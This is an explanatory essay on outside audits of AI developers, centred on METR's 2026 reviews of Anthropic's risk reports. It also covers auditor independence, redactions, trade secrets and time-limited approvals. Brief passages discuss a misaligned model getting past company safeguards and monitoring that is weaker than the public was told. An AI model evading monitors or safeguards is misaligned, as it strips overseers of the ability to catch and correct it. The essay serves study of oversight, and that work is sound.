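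Anthropic's August report covered its models up to July 15, 2026. The Next Web notes that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. METR's review of this part of the report appeared on October 20.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic had read them.

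METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

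A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would leave out the most useful part. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable of doing great harm, and to get past the company's safeguards. Take the chances as 5%, 5% and 20%, and treat them as independent. Someone who accepts all three figures multiplies them and gets 0.05%. Someone who accepts only the figure for capability can say that the risk is no more than 5%. These numbers are invented, and METR did not dismiss the other evidence entirely, but they show what happens when a more capable model arrives:

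| | Present model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is capable enough | 5% | 50% |
| Risk, accepting all three figures | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Highest possible risk, accepting only capability | 5% | 50% |

Both people might describe the present risk as low. Only the first has much reason to expect it to stay low.

The public can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of this kind, since a reviewer who saw more evidence than the public did, and was willing to criticise, reached the same conclusion. The public has much less reason to be confident that Anthropic would have noticed a high risk, and less reason than before the review to trust the company's public account of its monitoring. The withheld evidence was unfavourable in this case, and readers could not tell this from the public version, though one case can't establish that withheld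 evidence is usually unfavourable.

She should not extend the conclusion to later models without new evidence. In November METR reviewed a different part of the same report, on the risk that AI might dangerously speed up research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A judgement that depends on limited capabilities will not last long if capabilities are already close to such a threshold.

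### Is the auditor independent?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that the evaluator METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. On the first point, Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of them. Accountants who audit a company must usually meet stricter rules on such ties.

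Despite these ties, METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic planned revisions in response, and METR (2026) published a second review to cover them. But METR also agreed in October and November that the risk was low. Its independence would be tested more severely if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed.

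Gyges's point about authority would hold even if METR were perfectly impartial. Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. An honest auditor without legal powers can inform the public, but it can't make a company stop what it is doing.

Staffing also limits outside review. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and a place to work, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. If each of the six read 200 transcripts a day, they would need 21 years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's scan flagged. They will have to use AI for most of the reading, as Anthropic did, and decide how far to trust that AI. Working inside the company improves their access but may put more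 strain on their independence, because it brings them closer to the people they are assessing.

Who pays the auditor matters because the payer often chooses the auditor. Suppose three auditors in ten would approve a certain weak system. A developer that knows the auditors' reputations and can pick its own can always get approval. If a regulator assigns the auditor at random, the developer has a 30% chance. Cofone and Strandburg recognise that every intermediary between the public and a company may have interests of its own. They recommend considering how auditors get their funding, and suggest that representatives of affected groups might owe those groups a legal duty of loyalty. They also point out that an auditor may need both technical expertise and knowledge of the field where the system is used. Someone who understands machine learning but not emergency medicine might never think to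 test the system separately on infants.

### Trade secrets and redactions

Companies often object that an audit would expose their trade secrets. An auditor can promise confidentiality, as lawyers and expert witnesses do when a court lets them see secret documents under a protective order. In C-203/22, a case about automated credit scoring, the European Court of Justice similarly ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person concerned may see. Cofone and Strandburg add that a disclosure required by law does not count as misappropriating a trade secret. Such disclosure might still discourage useful innovation, but a company can protect some of its methods with patents, which it gets in exchange for publishing them.

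When evidence is confidential, the public must judge an audit without seeing what it was based on. METR's terms with Anthropic reduce this problem but do not remove it. For its November work, METR could say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said its aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

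Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can reasonably check the reasoning in that report themselves. They have to rely much more on METR's judgement for the November assessment, and METR warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

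An auditor can also compare what a company publishes with what it knows. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Anthropic's first report of this kind, drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer who sees both can say whether the redactions make the company look safer than it is, even if she can't reveal them.

### Approval that outlasts the model

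An audit examines a system at a particular time, but developers keep changing their systems. Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool that has just passed a perfect audit, and the vendor updates it eight times over the next year without a new audit. If each update independently has a 5% chance of introducing a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

The delay before a review appears can matter even when everyone works quickly. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report appeared 14 and 16 weeks after the last date the report covered. In June 2026, METR (2026) argued for reviewing companies at regular intervals instead of examining each model once on release. Regular reviews can cover models that a company uses internally before the public hears of them, as well as changes to its monitoring and training. They can still miss a harmful update made just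 after a review ends.

A hospital or regulator could approve only a named version of a system and have the approval lapse if the vendor changed the model, accuracy for any important group fell below a set level, or the tool began to serve new kinds of patient. An approval that depended on a model's limited capabilities would lapse when the model passed a test it had previously failed. In its reviews from March and May, METR similarly identifies the version of Anthropic's report it reviewed, lists what changed between versions, and promises a further review if the published text differs in ways that affect its opinion.
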